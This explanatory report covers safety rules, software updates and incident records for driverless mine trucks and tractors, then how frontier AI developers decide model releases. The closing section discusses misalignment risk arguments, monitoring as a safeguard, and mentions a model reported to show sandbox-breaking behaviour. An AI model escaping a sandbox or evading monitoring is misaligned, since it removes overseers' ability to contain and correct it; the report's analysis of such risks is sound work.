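The Regulation doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise or require the person to watch constantly. But the supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, and designers must avoid monitoring that demands long concentration. With 100 trucks per supervisor, a manufacturer can meet both requirements only if software reliably picks out the few trucks that need attention, so it has to test that software too.

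### Moving machinery out of most of the AI Act

A truck with AI in a safety function would have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In July 2026 the EU removed most of the overlap through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

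The amendment did not change the Machinery Regulation's starting date or drop the outside assessment. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, says the amendment is meant to reorganise the obligations, but that its effect will depend on what the Commission writes. There may be a gap of about 18 months when a machine-learned detector has to meet the Regulation's general safety requirements but no detailed legal requirements on matters such as its training data. During that gap, manufacturers can use recognised standards under the AI Act, if those standards are ready.

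### A driver at the controls

No American federal agency has to approve a driverless tractor before a company sells it. The general federal safety duty falls on employers, who must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. But Congress bars the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from spending money on enforcement at most farms with ten or fewer employees.

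California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, has a much stricter rule. Self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power must "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". Western Livestock Journal's *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* dates the rule to 1977. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, it was meant to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving tractors, both of which had killed or injured field workers.

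Manufacturers have tried to change the rule at least twice. California refused a petition from their trade association, and in June 2022 the state's standards board voted 4–3 against one from Monarch Tractor, which makes electric tractors that can run without a driver (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022). Monarch went through the state's process for a variance, a case-by-case exemption. For years it was the only company to do so, but a second, Agtonomy, has since applied.

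Cal/OSHA later stated in a memo that driverless tractors could work if no workers were in the danger zone. A farm could therefore use one in an empty field but not beside a picking crew. The board also set up an advisory committee, after which its staff offered four options:

- Allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields with people.
- Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing.
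- Review and approve every driverless machine before commercial use, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses.
- Make no new rule for now.

The California Farm Bureau argued that the rule requiring a driver on autonomous tractors was absurd because similar machines already worked without riders in parks and along roadsides. The difference is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a farm can train its workers to stay clear but a city can't train everyone who visits a park. A union representative on the committee wanted more information on incidents and near misses before the rule changed. The committee had found almost no injury data, largely because accident reports don't distinguish autonomous tractors from ordinary ones, so neither the growers nor the unions could show whether the machines made farms safer.

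Requiring approval for every machine would produce better data, but the growers doubted that Cal/OSHA could handle hundreds of applications. An investor warned that start-ups raising money every 18 months could not survive a year's wait for a permit. The proposal would also have to specify which software updates need new approval, or the state could approve a tractor that behaves quite differently by the next harvest.

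For cars, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* bars autonomous driving on public roads except as the state's regulations permit, which gives companies a known route to permission. The farm board's chair promised no quick decision, and none appears to have followed. In late 2026 the 1977 rule and the memo apparently still applied.

### Duties on everyone who builds the truck

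In Australia, a regulator can prosecute the truck's designer, manufacturer, importer or supplier for breaching a safety duty even if no one has been hurt. Under Western Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2020, which follows a national model, each of them must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the truck is without risk to the people who use it or work near it. They must also carry out or arrange the necessary tests and pass on the results, along with the conditions for safe use.

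This gives some legal force to the exchange of information that the state's 2015 mining code only recommended. A mine operator that asks for current safety information should also get what the manufacturer has learned since the sale.

A general duty also stays useful longer than a rule about where the driver stands. But nobody tells the manufacturer in advance whether it has done enough, and an inspector may not examine the question until after an accident.

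### After the truck hits someone

Suppose the truck hits a fitter who is crouching beside a broken-down vehicle. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so the detector's supplier could be liable as well as the truck's manufacturer. The fitter has to prove that a defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also ease the burden of proof if the technology's complexity would make the case excessively difficult to prove.

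Under the older European rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. Under the new Directive, that defence fails if the defect came from an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the truck safe, so a manufacturer can't avoid liability by leaving a known fault alone. The Directive also covers tractors, which the Machinery Regulation mostly leaves out. It doesn't cover damage to property used only for work, so the owner of a wrecked water cart would have to rely on a contract, insurance or another kind of claim.

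In the United States, the fitter would normally receive workers' compensation and, in exchange, could not sue the employer for negligence. The manufacturer has no such protection, so it is the obvious company to sue. In many states, the fitter would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. If the accident followed an update, the previous version of the software might be that alternative. American courts generally don't accept a repair made after an accident as proof that the product was defective, so the manufacturer can fix the software quickly without creating evidence against itself.

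### Version 8 arrives

A hypothetical Swedish mine runs 100 driverless trucks on version 7 of their software. Dust keeps setting off the person detector and stopping the trucks, so the manufacturer retrains the detector to raise fewer false alarms and calls the result version 8. Some of the safety evidence for version 7 still applies to version 8.

| Evidence for version 7 | Does it hold for version 8? | Work needed |
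|---|---|---|
| Records of how often people are in a truck's path | Yes, unless people behave differently around trucks that stop less | Keep counting |
| 30,000 mannequin trials without a miss | No, because the detector is new | Replay the recordings, then repeat some trials on the test area |
| Braking tests | Yes for the brakes, but the detector may be slower | Measure the response time again |
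| Fault injection | Only for parts the update doesn't affect | Unplug and blind the sensors again |
| Calculated hardware failure rate | Yes, if the hardware and its self-checks are the same | Confirm that they are |

A detector that takes 0.3 seconds longer adds 3.3 metres to the stopping distance at 40 km/h, which could matter more than the change in false alarms.

The mannequin trials took 300 days, so nobody will repeat all of them for every quarterly update. But if the team kept the sensor recordings, it can run version 8 on them in far less time. If version 8 finds the mannequin in all 30,000 recordings, it matches the original result. This works only if the sensors haven't changed and the developers didn't train the new detector on those recordings. A manufacturer that plans regular updates should therefore withhold some of its recordings from the training team from the day it makes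 them.

### Is it a substantial modification?

European Union law defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change, made after sale, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine and must sign a new declaration, unless they are a non-professional changing their own machine.

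| Change | Likely status | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's planned update to version 8 | Not a substantial modification | The manufacturer |
| A contractor raises the top speed to 60 km/h and connects a longer-range scanner to the safety controls | Substantial | The contractor, as the new manufacturer |
| The mine raises the speed and tells people to keep farther away | Arguable | The mine, at least under workplace law |

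The mine's speed increase is the hardest case. At 60 km/h the truck can't stop within the range of its sensors, even on a dry road. The faster truck needs a better sensor whether or not the mine buys one, so the change should count as substantial. Otherwise a company could avoid a manufacturer's duties by leaving out the protection that the change requires. Official guidance would help, but in April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) described "slow progress" on this topic. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm, expected the Commission's full guide in the last quarter of 2026.

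The European definition includes increased risk, while British Columbia's test for mines depends on new hazards. But the European definition excludes changes that the manufacturer planned, so it would not cover version 8 even if the new detector missed more people. The manufacturer must still keep its declaration up to date and correct any machine it has reason to believe does not comply. If a notified body examined the detector, the manufacturer must also tell it about changes that could affect compliance, and the body may have to approve them.

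The manufacturer is responsible for the new version, and someone at the mine should separately approve its use on that mine's roads. The truck must be able to show which safety software it is running, and a log of uploaded versions must remain available for five years. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, records of safety-related decisions must be kept for only one year. An injured worker generally has three years to bring a claim under the liability directive, so a manufacturer that deletes these records as soon as the law allows may destroy the best evidence of what the detector registered.

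### What version 7's clean record is worth

Suppose version 7 has run for 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. The engineers are 95% confident that version 8 is just as good, but see a 5% chance that retraining has introduced a fault that causes a dangerous failure once every 10,000 hours. The expected rate from that possible fault is:

0.05 × 1/10,000 = 5 per million hours

That is five times the truck's limit, and more clean hours on version 7 would not reduce it. The old hours still support claims about the brakes and the radio network, which the update did not change.

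If version 8 ran for about 16,500 hours without such a failure, the chance that the fault exists would fall to about 1%, and the expected failure rate to 1 per million hours. The manufacturer can collect those hours without putting anyone at risk by running version 8 in shadow mode while version 7 drives. At 6,000 hours a year per truck, the fleet would collect them in ten days. Those hours have to include a normal number of encounters with people.

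### Going back

After the shadow run, the mine could install version 8 on five parked trucks and keep version 7 ready to reinstall. It should test the return to version 7 beforehand, because if version 8 came with a new map format or a replacement camera, version 7 may never have run with either. The control system also has to manage trucks running both versions on the same road, even if the two versions need different amounts of road reserved for each truck.

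In EU law, a recall takes a product back from its user, while a withdrawal stops a product still in the supply chain from reaching users. The Regulation also lets the manufacturer correct a machine where it is, which is more likely than a return to the factory when a haul truck has a software fault. The manufacturer must act immediately and, if the fault endangers people, inform the national authorities. In the United States, OSHA cannot order a manufacturer to recall a tractor, but the road safety regulator oversees car recalls, which can consist entirely of a software update. When Waymo recalled 1,212 robotaxis in 2025 because they could hit gates and chains, it had already installed the fix.

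The mine should return to version 7 only if version 7 is safe. If the manufacturer wrote version 8 to fix a dangerous fault, going back would restore that fault, so the mine should stop the trucks until version 9 is ready.

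## What does the record in service show?

Before a fleet starts work, its manufacturer and the mine rely on assumptions they cannot fully test, for example that somebody will mark every new junction on the road. Accidents and near misses show which assumptions were wrong. The best public list of incidents comes from Western Australia, where the regulator publishes short summaries of those that mines have reported.

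Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched the summaries from January 2010 to May 2021 and found 61 incidents involving automated machines, 53 with haul trucks and eight with drill rigs. In the most common kind, with 18 cases, a person drove a vehicle into the stretch of road reserved for a driverless truck. The truck braked, but the vehicles still collided in seven cases. Trucks lost traction on wet roads in ten other incidents, and mechanical or electrical parts failed in another ten. So only about a fifth of the truck incidents came from broken parts, the kind of failure covered by the calculations engineers use to show that a truck meets its performance level.

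Some of the others had little to do with automation. In three cases a person was driving the truck. In another, lightning struck a truck, blew up a tyre and damaged the cab, where a driver would normally have been sitting.

Six of the eight drill incidents happened while a rig was moving. In one, somebody had entered the wrong boundary in the control system, and the rig drove past a line of cones into an area where people were working. Workers saw it and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres from a drill with an operator.

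These summaries don't include the hours the machines worked, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate. They also cover only what mines reported, and the state's rules required mines to report some events only when a driverless machine was involved.

British Columbia publishes more recent reports. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) for 22 to 28 December lists 20 incidents at the province's mines, six of them labelled autonomous. In five of the six, an empty truck slid into the oncoming lane, once after sliding 123 metres. In the sixth, a worker boarded a truck without the required protection. Trucks not labelled autonomous also slid that week. One hit another truck, and an operator needed a first-aid assessment for back injuries. The *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026) for 16 to 22 February includes an autonomous truck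 that spun out on a ramp and slid backwards. The following week's summary lists two loaded autonomous trucks that slid, one into the oncoming lane. These summaries don't give operating hours either, so they can't show whether driverless trucks slide more often than others.

### A turn that existed only in the software

A driverless truck and a water cart collided during a night shift in August 2014 at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a control room operator had sent the truck round an unmarked turning loop to reach an excavator while the cart was coming the other way. The cart's driver realised where the truck was going and tried to avoid it, but failed. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck was significantly damaged.

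The mine had assumed that a road released in the control system would also be visible to the people driving there. Its process for planning and assigning roads did not ensure this, and WorkSafe called the process inadequate. The mine had also assumed that the cart's driver would monitor the truck's path on a screen in the cab.

Commissioning tests would probably have missed the problem. To find it, the testers would have had to create a new road and then send in a driver who didn't know about it.

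### Fourteen seconds at Wilpinjong

At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, semi-autonomous dozers push away the rock above the coal, each along its own slot. A person in a control trailer makes the first push by remote control, and the dozer then repeats it alone for up to 12 passes. An excavator with an operator on board clears the ground behind the slots, where the dozers reverse before each push.

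On 27 May 2019 a semi-autonomous dozer reversed into an excavator. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), the excavator operator had discussed the afternoon's work with the dozer team, but not where each dozer would be. He thought all three dozers had moved to the southern end. He worked southwards behind a windrow, a bank of loose material that separated him from the dozers. Where the windrow ended, he moved into a slot that one of them was still using. The trainee supervising the dozers was looking into a fault on another machine, with an instructor present.

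The dozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways into the base of the rock face. It was still heading for its programmed position, so it kept reversing and hit the excavator several more times. The control system had no information about the excavator's location. It stopped the dozer only after the tracks had been slipping for five seconds, about 14 seconds after first contact. The excavator operator tried to radio for help, but the channel was busy. He was uninjured, though he needed help to get down because the collision had damaged the ladder.

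The mine had assumed that a windrow, radio conversations and a clear view would keep the machines apart. But the dozers moved so often that the windrow was unreliable, and a heap of excavated dirt blocked the operator's view. The excavator was also smaller than those the mine had used before. A damaged sensor had disabled one position system on it, and the mine had never fitted the other.

In its risk assessment, the mine had identified collision avoidance as a possible safeguard but decided it was not reasonably practicable. After the accident, it installed a system that stops any dozer within 20 metres of the excavator. It also required everyone entering the area to carry a device that can stop all dozers within 400 metres. This equipment was no cheaper after the accident, so the mine had probably underestimated the risk. It had increased its semi-autonomous dozers from one in 2015 to four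 in 2018 without considering whether the extra machines required extra safeguards.

In its preliminary assessment, the regulator found no material breach of safety law. It still advised mines, in a later report, to ask why they should not add a safeguard rather than why they should.

### Rain at Jimblebar

On 16 March 2019, after heavy rain, an empty driverless truck at Jimblebar slid out of its lane and collided with a loaded one. *BHP issued with improvement notice over Jimblebar crash*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, gives their speeds as about 14 km/h for the empty truck and 27 km/h for the loaded one. BHP attributed the collision to a slippery road and said nobody was hurt, according to AMSJ's *Autonomous mining trucks collide at Jimblebar*.

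In Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*, the state's director of mine safety, Andrew Chaplyn, said an earlier cause was BHP's failure to limit the trucks' speed for the unexpected rain. His department issued the mine with an improvement notice. The department's own code gave little guidance on heavy rain, only a general statement about suspending work in bad weather.

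When the mine's trucks had drivers, they slowed down on their own when the road looked wet and warned each other about slippery stretches. With driverless trucks, somebody had to notice the rain and enter a lower speed limit for each affected area. The mine had assumed that somebody would do this in time, and its safety depended on how quickly they did.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a similar collision in February 2020, when a driverless truck in Western Australia ran into the back of another on a ramp after rain. Both collisions involved only driverless trucks, but the second vehicle could as easily have been a water cart. Five slides in one week suggest that the problem persists in British Columbia too, although the province's summaries don't describe road conditions.

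### When a stopped truck starts again

An autonomous truck that loses radio contact stops, and someone may have to fetch it. In December 2019, two workers at a Western Australian mine were about to board two stopped trucks when the trucks drove forward.

WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two stopped autonomous trucks that resumed work while workers were nearby. A trailer that provided radio coverage had failed, and other vehicles near the trucks had lost contact. The control system put a protective bubble around those vehicles, which made the trucks stop. The trucks were still connected, but people on site believed that they had lost contact too and couldn't resume work. People then switched off the other vehicles one by one. When they switched off the last one, the bubble disappeared, and both trucks sounded their horns and resumed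 their previous command. One worker got into a cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The workers had assumed that a stationary truck was safe, but these trucks were in "exception mode", a pause that ended automatically once its cause had gone. The trucks needed to be in "suspended" mode before anyone approached. Lights on the trucks showed their mode, but the workers didn't notice the lights, and the trucks couldn't detect a person about to board. Earlier communication faults may also have made people less wary.

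In *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), as first issued, the regulator advised mines to define the states a truck must be in before people may approach it, and to make those states recognisable in the field. It also suggested moving stranded trucks by remote control, which protects people better than a light does because nobody has to walk up to the truck.

A similar restart had already caused a collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine on 11 February 2019. According to a press account quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, a driverless truck stopped when it lost its wi-fi connection. When the connection returned, it detected another truck parked behind it and stayed still, but then reversed into that truck. Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said the collision was "not the result of any failure of the autonomous system" (Burton, 2019, *Australian miner Fortescue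 says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*). If she was right, the system could hit a truck it had already detected even when no part of it had failed.

Australia's Mining Monthly's *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* describes another restart that put a worker at risk, in August 2023 at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. During a communications failure, an excavator operator put the bucket on the ground and left the cab. As the operator was returning, the connection came back, and a driverless truck reversed into the excavator. Nobody was injured. The state's chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, said the equipment had no defects, and the inspectorate advised mines to review how they start up after an outage. Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union wanted a stricter rule barring vehicles from operating while a worker is on the ground in the area.

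A mine can test for this problem during commissioning. The team can cut the radio link to see where the truck stops, then put a mannequin beside the wheel, restore the link, and check that the truck does not move.

### Screens, attention and trust

In many of the 18 cases where someone drove into a truck's path, the person had probably lost what engineers call situation awareness, an accurate idea of what is nearby and what it is about to do. Mines put screens in vehicles to prevent this, but several drivers went wrong while using them:

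- In 2014 a light-vehicle driver was looking at a screen mounted between the front seats, away from the road. The vehicle and a driverless truck stopped about 4 metres apart.
- In 2015 another driver was zooming out to find a truck's planned path when the truck turned towards him.
- In 2016 a water cart driver saw a truck on the screen, judged that there was room to pass, and collided with it.
- In 2019 a water cart driver misread a truck's position on the screen at night, while a light tower shone into the windscreen. The cart stopped 3 metres from the truck.

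In each case the information was available, but the driver couldn't find it, misread it or misjudged what it meant. A mine that checks only whether every vehicle has a working screen would miss all four problems. It could instead test whether drivers can predict a truck's next turn after a one-second glance, at night and with a light tower in front of them.

Over-trust is a different problem, in which people rely on a machine to do more than it safely can. In January 2018 a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 metres in front of a turning driverless truck. The truck braked to a stop, but might not have been able to on a wet road. The driver did not stop or report the incident. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the driver probably expected the truck to stop and went first on purpose. A short summary is not enough to confirm this, but it is plausible, because a driver who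 has seen trucks stop a hundred times has good reason to expect it again.

Drivers' over-trust could therefore grow as the trucks improve, and a mine's initial assumption that drivers will be careful could be wrong two years later. The mine in the 2018 case learned of the near miss only from the truck's recording. Other mines could search their recordings each month and count the vehicles that cut in front of trucks. Vehicles still do this. In the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly incident report* (2026) for late June, a light vehicle entered the path of a loaded autonomous truck at an intersection, and the truck stopped about 3 metres away.

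### Places with little or no record

Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for detailed incident records around the world and found them only in Australia. They also searched 91,957 injuries and near misses at American mines from 2010 to 2020 and found 76 that might have involved automation. None of these involved automated mining equipment, and most concerned things like automatic doors and conveyors.

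China has most of the world's driverless haul trucks, but comparable public summaries from its mines are hard to find. Nordqvist reports that the Chinese company CiDi has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China. Without incident counts from fleets like this, outsiders can't tell whether the Australian pattern applies in China.

The public account of two accidents involving driverless trucks at BHP's Escondida copper mine in Chile comes from a dispute between the company and a union. The union said that one truck hit a shovel on 25 August 2025, a week after another had overturned. It reported no injuries, but its leader, Patricio Tapia, said that people still work near the trucks, for example on road maintenance. BHP replied that it had trained more than 4,800 workers under its automation programme, according to Mining Weekly's *Escondida mine union warns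 of self-driving truck accidents*. Training is relevant to the danger Tapia described, but it doesn't explain why a truck overturned.

There is very little service data from farms. Published accounts of accidents with driverless tractors are hard to find, partly because few are in use and partly because of the gap in accident reports that California's advisory committee found. If 100 farms each ran one driverless tractor for 500 hours in a season and nobody was hurt, the rule of three would still allow for an injury rate as high as about one every 17,000 hours. Driverless forestry machines have no service record yet.

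### Did incidents at Jimblebar really fall by 90%?

Jimblebar also provides the best-known evidence that driverless trucks are safer. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) covers 998 truck incidents there between the financial years 2014 and 2018, while the mine was replacing driver-operated trucks with driverless ones. The rate for the whole site fell from 589 incidents per million hours of truck operation in the first year to 51 in the last, a drop of 91%.

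The yearly figures make this result look less secure. The rate rose to 858 in the second year, then fell to 724, 540 and finally 51, so almost all of the improvement came in a single year. The paper also gives an average of 921 for the whole period, which is higher than the rate in any single year and would be impossible if both calculations used the same hours.

The difference is much smaller when the two kinds of truck are compared directly. Trucks with drivers had 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks had 866, about 11% fewer. If the 866 is right, it is hard to see how a mine that had moved almost entirely to driverless trucks could have reached a rate of 51. Until somebody checks the hours, neither the 91% nor the 11% is a safe basis for approving another fleet.

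The types of incident are more informative. The next table uses the paper's incident counts and the hours implied by its two averages, about 585,000 hours with drivers and 499,000 without.

| Type of incident at Jimblebar | With drivers | Per million hours | Driverless | Per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to a driver or technician | 136 | 233 | 3 | 6 |
| Contact between a truck and another machine | 135 | 231 | 33 | 66 |
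| Slide (with drivers) or lane departure (driverless) | 20 | 34 | 190 | 381 |
| All types | 566 | 968 | 432 | 866 |

The drop in injuries is so large that it would remain even if the hours were seriously wrong. Injuries fell because drivers no longer sit in the trucks, where they hurt their backs and necks when an excavator dropped rock into the truck or the truck hit a rough patch of road. But this result covers only the people who used to sit in the trucks, so it doesn't show whether the water cart's driver is safer.

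The third row is a less fair comparison. A driverless truck records every time it leaves its lane, whereas a driver who slides a little may not report it. Driverless trucks also left their lanes for new reasons, such as stopping suddenly after losing the network. The table therefore probably overstates the increase in slides, although Pascoe and colleagues did find that driverless trucks slid more often.

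The mine's own records could also mislead in the other direction, by making driverless trucks look safer than they were. When the researchers first searched for health and safety incidents, some driverless-truck incidents that they knew about were missing. Staff had recorded many of them as financial losses, presumably because the trucks were damaged but had nobody inside. A company that counted only "safety" incidents could make its driverless fleet look better by filing accidents under another heading.

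Other things changed at the same time. The mine had opened only in 2013, so its staff were gaining experience throughout the study. After the water cart collision, the trucks also gained the ability to predict where nearby vehicles were heading and slow down earlier.

### Comparisons between mines

Rio Tinto has compared its driverless sites with its other surface mines. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report about 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at the driverless sites and 2.76 at the others.

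Most of the driverless sites are in Australia, so differences in roads, weather, training or regulators between Australian mines and mines elsewhere may explain part of the tenfold gap. However, mines with drivers depend on them to report near misses, according to a partner-content article in Mining Magazine that promotes driverless haulage. If many go unreported, the true gap could be even larger.

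The definition of a near miss matters even more. Pascoe and colleagues counted 135 occasions at Jimblebar when a driverless truck detected a possible collision with another machine. That is about 270 per million hours, a thousand times Rio Tinto's rate. The two companies almost certainly counted different things, so a mine can compare its own rate with either figure only if it knows what that company counted as a near miss.

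BHP made a similar claim in a 2022 speech, saying that Jimblebar's driverless trucks had 75% fewer collisions than its mines without them. It also reported that events that could have killed someone fell by 65% across its Western Australian iron ore business between 2018 and 2022. BHP credited automation with only part of that fall, since it was also fitting anti-collision systems to other vehicles.

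All these figures come from companies that had already spent heavily on driverless trucks. They all show a fall in collisions, though, and there is a good reason to believe it. At Jimblebar, there were 74 cases of trucks with drivers failing to give way to each other and none with driverless trucks, because the control system doesn't reserve the same road for two trucks. How much safer the trucks are overall is much less certain. A mine could get a better estimate by recording the same events in the same way for a year before and a year after the change, and comparing the results with a similar mine that kept its drivers.

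### The deaths that automation might prevent

Automation may not have made truck crashes on mine ramps rarer, but it makes them much less likely to be fatal, because no driver is on board. In August 2018 a driver in Western Australia lost control of a loaded haul truck on a long ramp and died when it crashed into a windrow, according to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267*. Three months earlier, a driverless truck in the same state had slid on a ramp and rolled onto its cab side.

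The benefit is less certain for people in other vehicles. On 24 July 2026, a haul truck and a light vehicle collided at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland, killing the light vehicle's passenger and injuring its driver. The truck had a driver, who was unhurt, according to Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026). Early reports in Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026) said the truck had reversed over the vehicle, but the regulator was still confirming what had happened. A driverless truck might have stopped if it had received the light vehicle's position, but the two people would still have been on the road, relying on a system that has failed to prevent some similar collisions.

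None of the driverless-truck incidents described here killed anyone, which is encouraging but doesn't yet prove much. Pascoe and colleagues cite five fatal haul truck accidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012. If the state had 1,000 haul trucks, each working 6,000 hours a year, that would be one fatal accident every 15.6 million hours. By the rule of three, driverless trucks would have to work about 47 million hours without a death to show that they are no worse. That would take 1,000 trucks nearly eight years, and Australia's driverless fleet only passed 1,000 in 2025. The trucks would also have to share the roads with a normal number of water carts and light vehicles during those hours.

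## How do frontier AI developers decide to release a model?

Frontier AI developers mostly write their own release rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists the capabilities they consider most dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model has one of these capabilities, the developer adds safeguards before releasing it. These might include a filter that blocks some requests, tighter security around the model's files, or a limit on who may use it. Britain's HSE sets a maximum yearly chance of a worker being killed, but none of the framework versions described here sets a maximum for catastrophe.

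### Three developers' rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition quantifies the severity of the harm but not its likelihood.

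A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological risk if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, but promises to say so publicly.

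Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers and for harmful manipulation. The company sets the alert thresholds in its tests low enough to trigger before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate before release.

Anthropic works from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. The company publishes periodic Risk Reports in which it makes its case for how much danger its models pose, including the danger from misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors, can request an outside review of these reports and must approve the reviewers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tests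 some models before release.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Thresholds for weapons and AI research, plus an assessment of misalignment | High or Critical capability | Critical capability level |
| Evidence | Tests of each model and a Risk Report | Capability and safeguard reports | Early-warning tests and a safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (under version 2.2, from 2025) | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | A corporate governance body |
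| Outsiders | Test some models; review Risk Reports | Test at OpenAI's discretion | Not a condition of release |
| Acceptance criterion | Judgement that the remaining risk is low | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Judgement that the safety case is adequate |

The last row contains no numbers. All three criteria are judgements, and people inside the company make them.

### From a promise to pause to a published argument

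Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was stricter as written. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

This commitment depended on measuring capability well, which proved difficult. The 2023 policy called for a safety buffer so that tests would give warning before models had grown sixfold in scale. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. By February 2026 it was struggling to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and it wrote that ruling this out took assessments that were "more subjective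 than we would like".

Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. In April it added that it remains free to pause even where the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.4 separates the company's own plans from what it recommends for the industry, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

The new approach more accurately reflects what the tests can establish, but it is harder to enforce. An outsider could see that a company had crossed a threshold and failed to pause. It would be much harder to show that a company's 70-page argument was slightly too weak.

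### One model, two releases

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it.

The split exists because the ability to find software vulnerabilities helps both companies repairing their software and criminals trying to break in. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in a test, or about 1,640. Restricting access resembles Deere's decision to sell driverless tillage to a limited group of farms, except that Anthropic selects customers mainly by what they intend to do.

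When Fable's filters block a request, an older and less capable model answers it instead. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. The drop is weak evidence for or against that claim because, like a drop in a tractor's needless stops, it could come from a better detector or a looser threshold. To tell which, one would need to know the share of dangerous requests that each version of the filter lets through.

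There was room to cut false alarms. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the filters conservatively to release the model quickly, and that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests.

### What does "low" rest on?

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. It had set out the underlying argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and updated it for the new model. The argument has eight numbered claims, and its structure is close to that of a safety case. Four of them carry much of the weight:

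- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment exists, monitoring and other safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.
- Anthropic has thought of the important ways in which things could go wrong.

The report also lists reasons to doubt the conclusion, for example that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

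The result depends heavily on what the words mean. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2% chance of hidden misalignment, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that safeguards would work. If every safeguard failure led to catastrophe, the risk from this route would be 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. With 1% and 70% it would be 0.3%, and with 5% and 55% it would be about 2.3%. These figures are invented, and not every failure would end in catastrophe, but people could agree on all the words and still disagree more than sevenfold about the risk. Engineers would treat that gap as the difference between performance levels.

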